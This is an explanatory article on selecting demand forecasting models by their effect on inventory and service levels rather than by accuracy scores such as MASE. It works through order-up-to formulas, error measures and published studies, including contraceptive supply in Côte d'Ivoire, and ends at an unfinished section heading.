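# Choosing Demand Forecasting Models by Inventory Outcomes Rather Than Accuracy

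## How does a demand forecast become stock, and how are the forecast and the stock measured?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will ask for over a future period, and inventory control means deciding how much of it to keep and when to order more. Inventory control relies on forecasts because suppliers take days or months to deliver and customers seldom wait that long, so a business has to order goods before knowing who will buy them. Ordering too much ties up money in stock, while ordering too little leaves some customers without the product.

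A company can usually choose among several forecasting models, from an average of the last few months to large neural networks trained on thousands of sales histories. The common method is to have each model forecast a past period and keep the one whose forecasts had the smallest average error against actual demand. Another method is to run each model's forecasts through an inventory simulation and compare how much stock the company would have held and how much demand it would have failed to meet. The two methods can pick different models. Following one item from forecast to shelf helps show why. An item here is one product at one stocking location, which planners often call an SKU, for stock-keeping unit.

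### From forecast to order to shelf

Suppose a spare part sells about ten units a month. The planner checks the stock on the first of every month, so the review interval, R, is one month. The supplier needs six months to deliver, so the lead time, L, is six months. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) uses both values in its study of a logistics company that supplies spare parts under contract. The other numbers for this item are illustrative.

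If the planner orders on 1 January, the stock arrives on 1 July. The next chance to order is 1 February, and that order arrives on 1 August. The stock on hand and on order after the January order therefore has to meet all demand until 1 August, which is seven months. This span, L + R, is the protection period, and the forecast has to cover all of it. Even an accurate forecast for next month alone is of little use to this planner, because nothing ordered today can arrive by then.

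Under an order-up-to policy the planner works out a single number, the level S. At each review the planner adds up the stock on hand and the stock on order (the inventory position) and orders enough to bring that sum up to S. The textbook formula, which Chin and colleagues applied to all 38 forecasting methods in their comparison, is

$$S = m(L+R) + z\,s\sqrt{L+R}$$

where

- $S$ is the order-up-to level, in units;
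- $m$ is the forecast of average demand per period, here per month;
- $L$ and $R$ are the lead time and the review interval, in the same periods;
- $s$ is the spread of the forecast error in one period, as a standard deviation;
- $z$ is the safety factor, a multiplier that the planner reads off the normal distribution for a chosen chance of getting through the protection period without running out: about 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%.

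The term $m(L+R)$ covers expected demand, and the rest is safety stock, which covers forecast error. With $m = 10$, $s = 4$ and a 90% target, expected demand over seven months is 70 units and the safety stock is 1.28 × 4 × √7, or about 14, so S is 84. If 20 units are on the shelf and 52 are on order on 1 January, the position is 72 and the planner orders 12.

The square root comes from treating the errors of different months as independent. Some errors then cancel, so the spread of a seven-month total is only about 2.6 times that of a single month. However, Prak, Teunter and Syntetos showed in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (2017) that errors persist over the lead time whenever planners estimate average demand from past sales, which makes this safety stock too small.

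Of the 84 units, about 60 are on order at any moment, because the part sells ten a month and has a six-month lead time. If demand stays at ten a month, the shelf holds about 24 units just after a delivery and about 14, the safety stock, just before the next.

Because the formula multiplies $m$ by seven, a forecast one unit a month too high keeps seven extra units on the shelf, and a forecast one unit too low removes seven. If the forecast is 8 units a month when it should be 10, the level drops by 14 and the item has no safety stock left on average, even though the planner set a 90% target and calculated the level correctly. The spread $s$ also affects the stock. Chin and colleagues took it from each forecasting method separately, so a method could change the stock through either $m$ or $s$.

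Simulation studies have used both fuller and simpler versions of this scheme. In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (2019), Petropoulos, Wang and Disney tested eleven forecasting methods and combinations with an order-up-to policy on 334 monthly series of industrial data. They added up the separate forecasts for each month of the lead time instead of multiplying one average, so the order could reflect a trend or seasonal peak. They counted the review interval as part of L. They also measured the spread of past errors over the whole lead time directly, so the safety stock is $z$ times that spread, with no square-root factor.

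By contrast, Soeseno, González and Chen use a simple simulation in *Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management* (2023). The order equals the forecast, it arrives immediately, and there is no safety stock. Few warehouses work like that, but the simplicity has two advantages. Forecast errors affect stock directly, with no stocking rule to dampen them, and anyone can follow the arithmetic by hand.

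### Measuring the forecast

All the accuracy measures start from the error in a single period, which is the forecast minus demand. If the forecast is 10 and customers ask for 8, the error is +2. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen use this sign in the chapter *Error measures* (2023) and warn that many forecasters use the opposite one. Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, subtract the forecast from demand, so the negative average errors they report for all eleven methods mean that every method forecast too high on average.

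The plain average of the errors is the bias. A positive bias means over-forecasting, a negative bias under-forecasting. Bias can be zero for a poor forecast, since large errors in both directions cancel, so forecasters measure accuracy separately. With $f_t$ for the forecast in period $t$, $d_t$ for demand and $n$ periods, the two most common measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

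$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|f_t-d_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t-d_t)^2}$$

MAE is the average size of a forecast's misses, in units. RMSE is also in units, but squaring gives large misses extra weight. An example from Kolassa and colleagues shows how the choice between them can matter. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11, so its bias is 0 and its MAE is 1. Another alternates with demand but is always half a unit too low, so its bias is −0.5 and its MAE is 0.5. The biased forecast is more accurate on both measures. If demand instead jumps to 20 in one of the months when it would have been 10, the biased forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but it has the higher RMSE, about 3.4 against 3.0.

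MAE and RMSE share a weakness when a company has many items. An MAE of 15 is excellent for an item that sells 2,000 a month and dreadful for one that sells 30, and an average over both says mostly how well the model did on the fast seller. Percentage errors look like the obvious repair, but they require dividing by demand, and spare parts and other slow movers have many periods in which demand is zero. Hyndman and Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), proposed dividing by something steadier. Their mean absolute scaled error, MASE, compares the model's MAE with the average error that a "same as last time" forecast, known as the naive forecast, would have made on the item's earlier history. If $h_1, \dots, h_T$ is that history, then

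$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\dfrac{1}{T-1}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{T}|h_t-h_{t-1}|}$$

MASE has no units, so forecasters can average it over fast and slow items, and it still works when demand is sometimes zero. A MASE of 0.5 means that the model's errors were on average half as large as the naive forecast's errors in the earlier history. Competitive methods can score above 1, partly because a model may have to forecast many periods ahead while the naive forecast is for only one period ahead. Kolassa and colleagues cite values of 1.38 for monthly data and 2.28 for yearly data from such methods. Because MASE uses absolute errors, it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, and it favours forecasts below average demand for items whose demand is often zero.

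The difficulty for anyone comparing studies is that the name MASE covers several calculations. Four of the works above each define it differently.

| Work | Error on top | What it is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Hyndman and Koehler | Average error per period | Average error of "same as last period" on the earlier history |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Average error per period | Average error of "same as this month last year" on the earlier history |
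| Soeseno and colleagues | Average error per period | Average error of "same as last period" on the very periods under test |
| Chin and colleagues | Error in total demand over a six-month lead time | Error, over the same six months, of a forecast that repeats the average of the last three known months |

The version with the seasonal benchmark gives higher scores than the original when last year's figure predicts demand better than last month's, as it does for strongly seasonal goods, and lower scores when last month's figure predicts better. Scores in the version from Soeseno and colleagues depend on the test period. If demand is erratic in those weeks, the denominator rises and every model appears more accurate. Kolassa and colleagues regard this version as a common miscalculation, though a defensible measure in its own right.

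Consistent bias raises the lead-time version of the error much more than the period-by-period version. A forecast that is ten units too low every month is 60 units too low over six months. If the misses alternate between ten units too high and ten too low, the six-month total is exact. Both forecasts have an MAE of 10 units per month. The lead-time error is arguably more relevant for a planner who orders six months ahead, but its values aren't comparable with those from the original formula.

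The overall score also depends on how the results for individual items are combined. Suppose a model misses by 40 units on a fast-selling item where the yardstick forecast misses by 50, and by 3 units on a slow-selling item where the yardstick misses by 1. The ratios are 0.8 and 3.0, which average 1.9, so the model looks much worse than the yardstick. Adding up the errors before dividing gives 43/51, or 0.84, so the model looks clearly better. Chin and colleagues found a similar difference with TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google pretrained on many time series. It scored 1.044 and ranked eighth when they averaged the ratios item by item, but scored 0.831 and ranked first when they pooled the errors, on a somewhat larger set of items. When the yardstick had no error, the item-by-item version used the model's raw error in units to avoid dividing by zero. Chin and colleagues note that their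 score is not the conventional MASE and that a value below 1 does not necessarily mean that a model beats the yardstick.

These choices can make little difference within one study. When Chin and colleagues changed the naive benchmark to look back one, three or twelve months, the ranking of the methods hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.99 or more). MASE can therefore rank models tested on the same items with the same formula, but it cannot rank a model from one paper against a model from another.

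### Measuring the stock and the service

The amount of stock is the simpler side to measure. Days of inventory, or DOI, expresses average stock as the number of days of sales it would cover:

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{average stock}}{\text{average demand per day}}$$

An average stock of 300 units for an item that sells 10 a day is 30 days of stock. Companies usually calculate this in money. Soeseno and colleagues do too, dividing the average cost of the inventory by the cost of goods sold and multiplying by the number of days in the period. Cost of goods sold counts only what customers received, which is less than they asked for when the item is out of stock. This difference matters in the worked example below.

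Service has several measures, and people in the same company may mean different ones by "95% service". The stockout rate is the share of demanded units that the company could not supply from stock:

$$\text{Stockout rate} = \frac{\text{units demanded but not supplied}}{\text{units demanded}}$$

The fill rate is the share of demanded units that customers got at once, or one minus the stockout rate. The cycle service level is the share of periods, or of replenishment cycles, that end without a stockout. Vandeput, in *Inventory Optimization* (2020), gives the example of weekly orders and a 95% cycle service level, which means enough stock in 19 weeks out of 20. He adds that this figure doesn't measure how much is missing in the twentieth week.

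An item with a high cycle service level can still have a low fill rate. Suppose customers ask for 10 units a week for nineteen weeks and get them, and in the twentieth week a single workshop asks for 210 when only 20 are in stock. The cycle service level is 95%, but the fill rate is 52.5%, because 210 of the 400 units demanded were supplied. Conversely, an item that falls one unit short of a demand for 100 every week has a fill rate of 99% and a cycle service level of zero.

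The safety factor $z$ in the order-up-to formula sets a cycle service level, because it is calculated from the probability of any shortage during the protection period. A planner who chooses $z$ for 90% and then checks the fill rate is comparing two different measures, which would differ even if the forecast were statistically perfect.

For items with intermittent demand, meaning demand that is zero in many periods, the service level also depends on which periods are counted. Boylan and Syntetos, in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2021), distinguish a cycle service level over all cycles from one over only the cycles with demand. In the spare-parts data of Chin and colleagues, 70% of the monthly entries are zero. If the company never stocked an item with that pattern, the item would score 70% over all months and zero over the months with demand, because a stockout can't occur in a month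 without demand.

The complete-order fill rate is the share of orders in which every requested item was available. It is the strictest measure in common use, and companies use it when their customers order several items together. A repair crew that gets nine of ten parts still cannot finish the repair, and the spare-parts company that Chin and colleagues studied earns its money by completing orders. Even if each item is in stock 95% of the time, an order for ten items goes out complete only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), assuming shortages are independent.

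Chin and colleagues measured the share of orders that went out complete by replaying 20,330 real orders against the simulated stock. An order with one missing item counted as a failure, took nothing from stock and was not backordered. Their operating target was for at least 80% of the equipment fleets under contract to have at least 80% of their orders go out complete. Public datasets don't record which items customers ordered together, so for those they used what they call a fill proxy, the share of months with demand in which the stock covered all of it. Items that nobody requested got a perfect score. The proxy is closer to a cycle service level over months with demand than to a fill rate in units.

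Stock and service have to be reported together, because either is easy to perfect alone. Soeseno and colleagues point out that a company can get the lowest possible DOI by holding no stock, and can have hardly any stockouts by keeping its warehouse full.

### Two forecasts with the same error

A five-week example for one item shows what an accuracy score can leave out. Demand is 100, 120, 80, 110 and 90 units, an average of 100 a week. Forecast A is always 10 units too low and forecast B always 10 too high. As in the simulation by Soeseno and colleagues, each week's order equals the forecast and arrives at once, before the week's sales. Leftover units carry over to the next week, and shortages are lost sales. In the earlier history, the naive forecast missed by 20 units on average.

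| Week | Demand | A: order and stock after delivery | A: units short | B: order | B: stock after delivery | B: left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 130 | 140 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 90 | 110 | 30 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 120 | 150 | 40 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| Average | 100 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 130 | 30 |

DOI here is the stock after delivery and before sales, divided by average demand. For A, that is 90 units divided by 100 units a week, which is 0.9 weeks, or 6.3 days. The same calculation gives DOI for B and for a perfect forecast, so the three can be compared.

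| Measure | Forecast A | Forecast B | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| MAE | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| RMSE | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| MASE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stockout rate | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fill rate | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Cycle service level | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Days of inventory | 6.3 | 9.1 | 7.0 |

Forecasts A and B have the same MAE, RMSE and MASE but lead to different stock results. Stocking to A leaves one unit in ten of demand unmet and runs short every week, while stocking to B meets all demand but holds 2.8 more days of stock. Which is better depends on what a lost sale costs compared with a day of stock, and no accuracy measure includes either cost. Bias is the only forecast measure in the table that distinguishes the two. Kolassa and colleagues describe a tracking signal, the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE, and a rule of thumb that a forecast is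 biased when the signal repeatedly goes beyond ±4. This check would have flagged both forecasts, since after five weeks the signal is −5 for A and +5 for B.

The errors of A and B are equal and opposite, but they affect stock differently. B's leftover units accumulate because they stay on the shelf and the next order does not account for them. Ten units are left over in week 1, another ten are added in week 2, and by the end of week 5 there are 50. A's shortages do not accumulate, because unserved customers leave and stock cannot fall below zero, so each week starts with only the new delivery.

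That asymmetry depends on the assumption of lost sales. If A's customers had waited for their goods instead, as in the simulation by Petropoulos and colleagues, each delivery would have gone first to customers still waiting from the week before. The shortfall would have grown from 10 units in week 1 to 50 in week 5, and 150 of the 500 units, or 30%, would have reached customers late. The stockout rate would have been three times as high with the same forecast and the same MASE.

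B's figure depends heavily on the ordering rule and the length of the test. If average demand and B's error stayed the same for a year, B's leftovers would reach 520 units, and its average stock over the 52 weeks would cover about 26 days instead of 9. A would still show 6.3 days and a 10% stockout rate. An order-up-to rule stops B's leftovers from growing because the planner subtracts the stock already on the shelf before ordering. If B's forecast sets the order-up-to level each week and delivery is still immediate, the leftover stays at 10 units and DOI is 7.7 days, only 0.7 more than with a perfect forecast. Over-forecasting therefore looks far worse in a simulation that orders the bare forecast than in one with a normal stocking rule.

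Measured stock also depends on when it is counted. At the end of each week, after sales, A and the perfect forecast both leave no stock, and B leaves 2.1 days of stock. Just after delivery, even a perfect weekly forecast gives seven days of stock, because a whole week's goods have just arrived. The models that Soeseno and colleagues chose by MASE give between 6.9 and 7.4 days on their three weekly datasets, which is consistent with counting after delivery.

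Their formula for DOI, which divides by cost of goods sold, would also make A look better. With A, only 90 units sell each week, so 90 units of stock cover 7.0 days of sales, the same as with the perfect forecast. A manager who looked only at days of inventory would see nothing wrong with A. Their version of MASE takes the naive error from the test weeks (27.5 units on average), so both forecasts would score 0.36 instead of 0.5.

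## What changes when models are picked on stockouts or stock held instead of MASE?

Forecasts A and B in the five-week example had equal errors by design. Real candidate models also differ in accuracy, so a planner who picks one for its effect on stock may have to accept larger errors. Soeseno and colleagues published an early test of how much larger those errors are and what the planner gains in return. Other researchers had already tuned forecasting models directly on simulated inventory. Soeseno and colleagues kept the training unchanged, ran the trained models through a stock simulation, and picked the best model on each measure.

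The three work at Inventec, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and their study grew out of a 2020 contest run by USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. In its call for entries, *Intelligent Forecasting* (2020), USAID offered $20,000 for the model that most accurately predicted monthly use of 11 contraceptives at 156 health facilities in Côte d'Ivoire. The call lists stockouts, overstock and expired products among the results of poor prediction, but the organisers scored the entries on MASE. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inventec's entry won.

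### Datasets and candidates

Soeseno and colleagues used a public version of the contest data and added three weekly datasets.

| Dataset | What one series records | Number of series | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptives, Côte d'Ivoire | Monthly use of one product at one health site | 762 | 42 months |
| US dairy | Weekly US consumption of one dairy product | 5 | 484 weeks |
| Walmart | Weekly sales of one product group at one site | 30 | 278 weeks |
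| Kaggle store demand | Weekly sales of one product | 500 | 261 weeks |

The candidates were LightGBM and LSTM models, each with a different combination of settings and input features. LightGBM is Microsoft's program for building many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sales history in order. Each model learned from all the series in a dataset at once, using recent values, patterns such as the share of zeros, and statistics such as the recent average. Soeseno and colleagues sampled about 3,000 combinations per model type when comparing ways to validate models, and kept the last three months of each dataset for testing.

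The stock simulation uses the rule from the five-week example, in which each order equals the forecast and arrives immediately. For each dataset and family, the table gives the model with the lowest MASE, the one with the lowest stockout rate and the one with the lowest DOI.

| Dataset | Picked on | LightGBM: MASE | Stockouts | DOI | LSTM: MASE | Stockouts | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
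| Contraceptives | MASE | 1.14 | 45.9% | 28.4 | 1.26 | 41.4% | 39.3 |
| | Stockouts | 1.34 | 34.1% | 42.7 | 1.36 | 37.7% | 44.8 |
| | DOI | 1.39 | 61.6% | 20.0 | 1.40 | 48.9% | 33.6 |
| Dairy | MASE | 0.85 | 3.91% | 7.24 | 0.99 | 3.90% | 7.35 |
| | Stockouts | 0.97 | 3.36% | 7.40 | 1.28 | 3.01% | 7.74 |
| | DOI | 0.95 | 4.82% | 7.14 | 1.22 | 6.00% | 7.16 |
| Walmart | MASE | 0.82 | 3.49% | 6.88 | 0.98 | 3.57% | 6.93 |
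| | Stockouts | 0.83 | 3.42% | 6.89 | 1.15 | 2.60% | 7.13 |
| | DOI | 3.47 | 21.4% | 5.50 | 2.79 | 17.0% | 5.84 |
| Kaggle | MASE | 0.65 | 3.27% | 6.93 | 0.77 | 3.10% | 7.01 |
| | Stockouts | 0.76 | 2.37% | 7.12 | 1.42 | 1.28% | 7.63 |
| | DOI | 1.54 | 8.23% | 6.72 | 1.54 | 10.2% | 6.44 |

The choice of measure matters most for contraceptives. With LightGBM, moving from the best-MASE model to the best-stockout model cuts unmet demand from 45.9% to 34.1% but raises stock from 28.4 to 42.7 days. Moving to the best-DOI model instead cuts stock by 8.4 days but raises unmet demand to 61.6%. The best-stockout and best-DOI models are almost equally inaccurate, with MASEs of 1.34 and 1.39, yet the best-stockout model results in more than twice as much stock. Picking on stockouts favours models that tend to over-forecast, while picking on DOI favours models that tend to under-forecast.

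Picking models on stockouts also changes which family leaves less demand unmet. The most accurate LSTM is less accurate than the most accurate LightGBM model, but it leaves less demand unmet (41.4% against 45.9%) because its forecasts lead to 11 more days of stock. Among the models with the fewest stockouts, LightGBM is better than the LSTM on all three measures.

On the Walmart data, picking LightGBM on stockouts barely changes the results. The stockout rate goes from 3.49% to 3.42% and MASE from 0.82 to 0.83. Picking on DOI saves only 1.4 days of stock, but it gives a MASE of 3.47 and leaves 21.4% of demand unmet.

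For the LSTM on the Kaggle data, a large loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. The model with the lowest stockout rate has nearly twice the error of the most accurate one (1.42 against 0.77), but it cuts the stockout rate from 3.10% to 1.28% and needs only 0.6 days of extra stock.

### Why a perfect forecast gives 7 days or 30

Stock on the shelf just after a delivery either goes to customers during the period or is still there at the end. Measured in days of demand, that gives

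$$\text{DOI} = P\,(1 - \text{stockout rate}) + U$$

where $P$ is the number of days in a period and $U$ is the unsold stock at the end of it. With a perfect forecast the stockout rate and $U$ are both zero, so DOI equals $P$. That is the 7 days of the five-week example for weekly series, and about 30 days for monthly ones. The 28.4 days for contraceptives and the 6.9 days for Walmart therefore don't mean that clinics hold four times as much stock as Walmart. Both figures are close to one period's supply, and they differ because one simulation orders monthly and the other weekly.

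The equation assumes that the simulation counts stock after delivery and divides it by all recorded demand. The Walmart results fit this assumption. For the LightGBM model with the best DOI, 7 × (1 − 0.214) is 5.50, the same as the DOI in the table, so almost nothing was left unsold. If Soeseno and colleagues had divided by the goods actually supplied, as their printed formula implies, no weekly DOI could have fallen below 7.

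On this reading, any DOI below $P$ means the forecasts were too low on average, since the stock after a delivery is never smaller than the delivery. Forecasts from the most accurate LightGBM models were at least 5% too low for contraceptives, 2% too low for Walmart and 1% too low for Kaggle. Forecasts from the model with the best DOI for contraceptives were at least a third too low.

The equation also separates the stock that clients used from the stock that stayed on the shelf. For contraceptives with LightGBM, taking a month as 30 days:

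| Picked on | Days of stock used by clients | Days of unsold stock | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 16.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 |
| Stockouts | 19.8 | 22.9 | 42.7 |
| DOI | 11.5 | 8.5 | 20.0 |

All three models produce both shortages and surpluses, in different clinics or different months. The model that does best on stockouts adds 14.3 days of stock, of which clients use only about 3.5. A forecast biased upward everywhere also adds stock in clinics that already had enough. Moving stock between places addresses this problem more directly, and Côte d'Ivoire has begun to do so. *Stockouts → Solutions* (Bamba, 2026) describes how regional pharmacists trained in April 2026 on a tool that recommends transfers of family planning products between regions.

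### Why one inventory measure is not enough

A model can get a perfect score on either inventory measure without any sales data. Forecasting zero for every item gives a DOI of zero, and forecasting a million units for every item gives a stockout rate of zero. MASE doesn't have this problem because only a perfect forecast gets the best possible score, zero.

Soeseno and colleagues avoided picking these useless forecasts only because every candidate model was trained to predict demand. If the pool had included a model that always forecasts zero, it would have won on DOI in all four datasets.

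The Walmart model with the best DOI had a MASE of 3.47, while the thousand LightGBM configurations that ranked highest in validation averaged 0.86 on the Walmart test data. Its training appears to have gone wrong, and it had the lowest DOI because its forecasts were far too low. In this simulation, DOI can fall below 7 days only if some customers go unserved, so a DOI of 5.50 days requires a stockout rate of at least 1 − 5.50/7, or 21.4%.

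The winner on a single measure therefore depends heavily on which candidates are in the pool. No LightGBM candidate for Walmart over-forecast enough to get stockouts below 3.42%, but one LSTM candidate reached 2.60%. Searching more configurations would make this worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a model that is badly wrong in the direction that improves its score.

Later work has tried to avoid the problem by using more than one measure. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) combines several forecasts, optimising accuracy and inventory cost together. On spare-parts data, the combinations fell between the individual methods that held too much stock and those that often ran out. Another approach is to set a minimum service level and then minimise stock.

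### Is the most accurate model a decent compromise?

Soeseno and colleagues conclude that choosing models by MASE gave a "decent trade-off" between stock and stockouts. This is roughly right on the weekly datasets, where the most accurate models left 3.1% to 3.9% of demand unmet and held a week's supply of stock, give or take 0.4 days.

Even there, some companies would do better with another model. If customers ask for 100 units of each Kaggle product a week, the LSTM picked on stockouts holds about 9 more units than the most accurate LSTM and supplies 1.8 more each week. At an illustrative holding cost of a quarter of the purchase price per year, each extra unit supplied costs a little over 2% of that price. A shop with a margin above that would prefer the less accurate model.

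For contraceptives the claim is much weaker. The most accurate LightGBM model falls between the other two on both stockouts and stock held, but this is close to automatic, because those two were chosen for having the lowest stockouts and the lowest stock. It doesn't show that the balance is a good one. If clients ask for 100 units a month, the model with the lowest stockouts holds about 48 more units than the most accurate model and turns away about 12 fewer requests a month. Each extra request met therefore requires holding about four more units for a month, which at the same holding cost comes to about 8% of the price of one unit. A programme that values the harm of turning a client away at more than that would do better with the lowest-stockout model than with the most accurate one.

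Most health programmes would put it far higher. Bamba and Ng'Eno (2026), in *When Supply Works, Women Choose*, interviewed a midwife in Côte d'Ivoire who remembered a teenage girl returning for her second contraceptive injection and finding it out of stock. The girl declined the pill and came back months later pregnant. USAID officials told Hewage and colleagues that decision-makers were particularly interested in the upper bounds of forecasts because they wanted to avoid stockouts, but the contest required only a single number per month. Surplus stock can also expire, a cost the 8% figure does not include.

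A programme could reasonably reject all three models, because even the one with the fewest stockouts is far from Côte d'Ivoire's national target of 5% for family planning products, reported by Bamba (2026) in *90% to 10% in One Year*. The target may not measure the same thing as the simulation, which counts the share of units not supplied. Health surveys such as the one in *Trends in and Correlates of Short-Acting Contraceptive Stock-Outs* usually count the share of clinics that have run out of a product. But if a clinic has steady demand and fails to meet 34% of it, a surveyor arriving on a random day would have about a one in three chance of finding it out of stock.

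### How far the results carry

Soeseno and colleagues do not state which configurations competed for the places in their table, or whether they picked the winners on validation data or on the three test months. The scores appear to come from the test months, because the LightGBM winner's MASE of 1.14 for contraceptives is close to the 1.19 that the top thousand configurations averaged in testing, compared with 0.86 in validation. In all eight combinations of dataset and family, each winner has the best score of the three winners on the measure that selected it. This would be certain if Soeseno and colleagues had picked the winners on the test data, but good validation could also produce it. If they did use the test data, part of each winner's advantage is luck that would not last into the next quarter.

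The test is also short. Each clinic places three orders per product in three months, and the five dairy series have about 65 weekly observations in total. Leftover stock had little time to build up, so a longer test would probably make models that tend to over-forecast look more expensive.

The simulation has no lead time and no safety stock. With a lead time of several months, a model's errors would accumulate over the wait. Safety stock would prevent many of the shortages, so the 45.9% comes from ordering exactly the forecast amount and does not predict what clinics would experience. A programme could keep the accurate forecast and order extra stock.

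Another problem with the contraceptive data is that the column contestants had to predict, stock distributed, records only what clinics handed out. A client who left with nothing doesn't appear in it, so the simulation understates demand wherever real clinics ran out. Every unit the simulation counts as unmet is one that a real clinic supplied. According to the contest page, Zindi's *USAID's Intelligent Forecasting Challenge* (2020), some zeros mean only that a clinic did not report. If such a zero remained in the cleaned data, the simulation would treat that month's order as surplus. Hewage and colleagues removed every series with stockouts or missing values from their version, which left 1,360 of 1,454 series.

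The low stockout rates on the Walmart and dairy data partly reflect aggregation. Each Walmart series totals a product group at one site, and each dairy series covers the entire country. Errors for individual products cancel in such totals, but a surplus of one cereal brand doesn't help a shopper who wants another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) simulated ordering exactly the forecast amount for daily sales of individual products from one food department in Walmart's Californian stores. Its seven models had fill rates between 53% and 63%, compared with about 96.5% for the most accurate model on the weekly totals. Part of the gap arises because the simulation doesn't carry leftover stock over to the next day.

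Their results also show that the choice of model can depend on how much a shortage costs. An LSTM had the lowest RMSE and MAE, while a temporal convolutional network, another kind of neural network, had the highest fill rate. When a unit short cost twice as much as a unit left over, the LSTM was cheapest, at 1.86 a day against 1.89 for the convolutional network. When a unit short cost five times as much, the convolutional network was cheaper, at 3.67 against 3.70, and at ten times as much the gap widened, with costs of 6.65 against 6.78.

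## Why does the forecast with the lowest error often run short?

When Marik and colleagues raised the cost of a shortage, the cheapest model changed but the accuracy scores stayed the same. For items that sell irregularly, the forecast with the best accuracy score is usually a low one.

Suppose a spare part has no demand in 60% of months, and a workshop orders five in the other 40%. That many zeros is not unusual. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* reports that individual products in Walmart's data had no sales on about 60% of days. The forecaster knows the spare part's probabilities exactly and has to give one number for next month. The candidates are 0, 5 and the average demand, which is 0.4 × 5 = 2.

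| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.4 × 25 = 10 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 |
| 5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 25 = 15 |

If demand is 5 units in 40% of months and 0 in the rest, a forecast of 0 has the lowest absolute error and a forecast of 2 has the lowest squared error. MASE ranks forecasts the same way as absolute error, since it only divides by the naive forecast's average error. If demand is independent from month to month, the naive forecast misses by 5 in 48% of months, or 2.4 units on average. Always forecasting zero therefore gives a MASE of about 0.83, which is lower than for forecasting average demand (1.00) or 5 (1.25), even though a company that stocked to the zero forecast would never meet any demand.

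### Why absolute error favours the median and squared error the mean

Raising a forecast by one unit increases the absolute error by one if demand is at or below the old forecast, and reduces it by one if demand is higher. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error only while demand is more likely than not to exceed it, so the expected error is lowest at the median, the level with half the probability on either side. The spare part has only a 40% chance of any demand, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error. This would still be true if the workshop ordered 500 units instead of five.

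Size does matter for squared error. For a forecast $f$ and uncertain demand $D$ with mean $\mu$,

$$E[(f-D)^2] = \text{Var}(D) + (f-\mu)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the forecast with the lowest error is the mean, which makes the second term zero. For the spare part, the expression is 6 + (f − 2)², which gives the 10, 6 and 15 in the table.

These are old results in statistics, but their consequence for comparing forecasts is easy to overlook. Kolassa (2020) made the general point in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*. Two forecasters with the same correct beliefs about demand can give different forecasts, and the error measure determines which of them looks better.

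A forecast far below the mean can have a lower absolute error than the mean itself, as a simulation of volatile asset prices in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows. The "statistician" knows the process behind the prices and always forecasts the true mean. The "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day, about a twentieth of the long-run average. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist's mean absolute error is 0.96 and the statistician's is 0.97. The statistician has a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. A forecaster who knows the process and aims for the lowest absolute error achieves 0.86 by forecasting less than half the true mean.

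Sales of slow-selling goods have the same kind of lopsided distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) gives three items whose daily sales follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. For all three, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error. The fastest seller sells about four units a week, but its seven daily forecasts add up to zero.

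Percentage error favors even lower forecasts than absolute error does. A forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while a forecast of 40 against demand of 10 misses by 300%. For a skewed demand pattern that averages 2 units, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates that the best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.68 under absolute error and 0.69 under absolute percentage error. Businesses mostly use the two measures that favor lower forecasts. In the most recent survey Gneiting cites, from 2007, 44% of respondents used absolute percentage error, 36% absolute error and 9% squared error.

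The organisers of the M5 forecasting competition, which used Walmart's sales data, kept the scaling from MASE but squared the errors. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that absolute errors would have given better scores to forecasts close to zero, whereas the organisers wanted forecasts of average sales.

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical comparison that found only small discrepancies between the common measures. That is plausible for fast sellers with roughly symmetric demand, because their median and mean nearly coincide. But stocking exactly the median or mean of such an item still means running out about half the time. Switching from absolute to squared error removes the pull towards zero but does not prevent these shortages.

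### The stock level with the lowest cost

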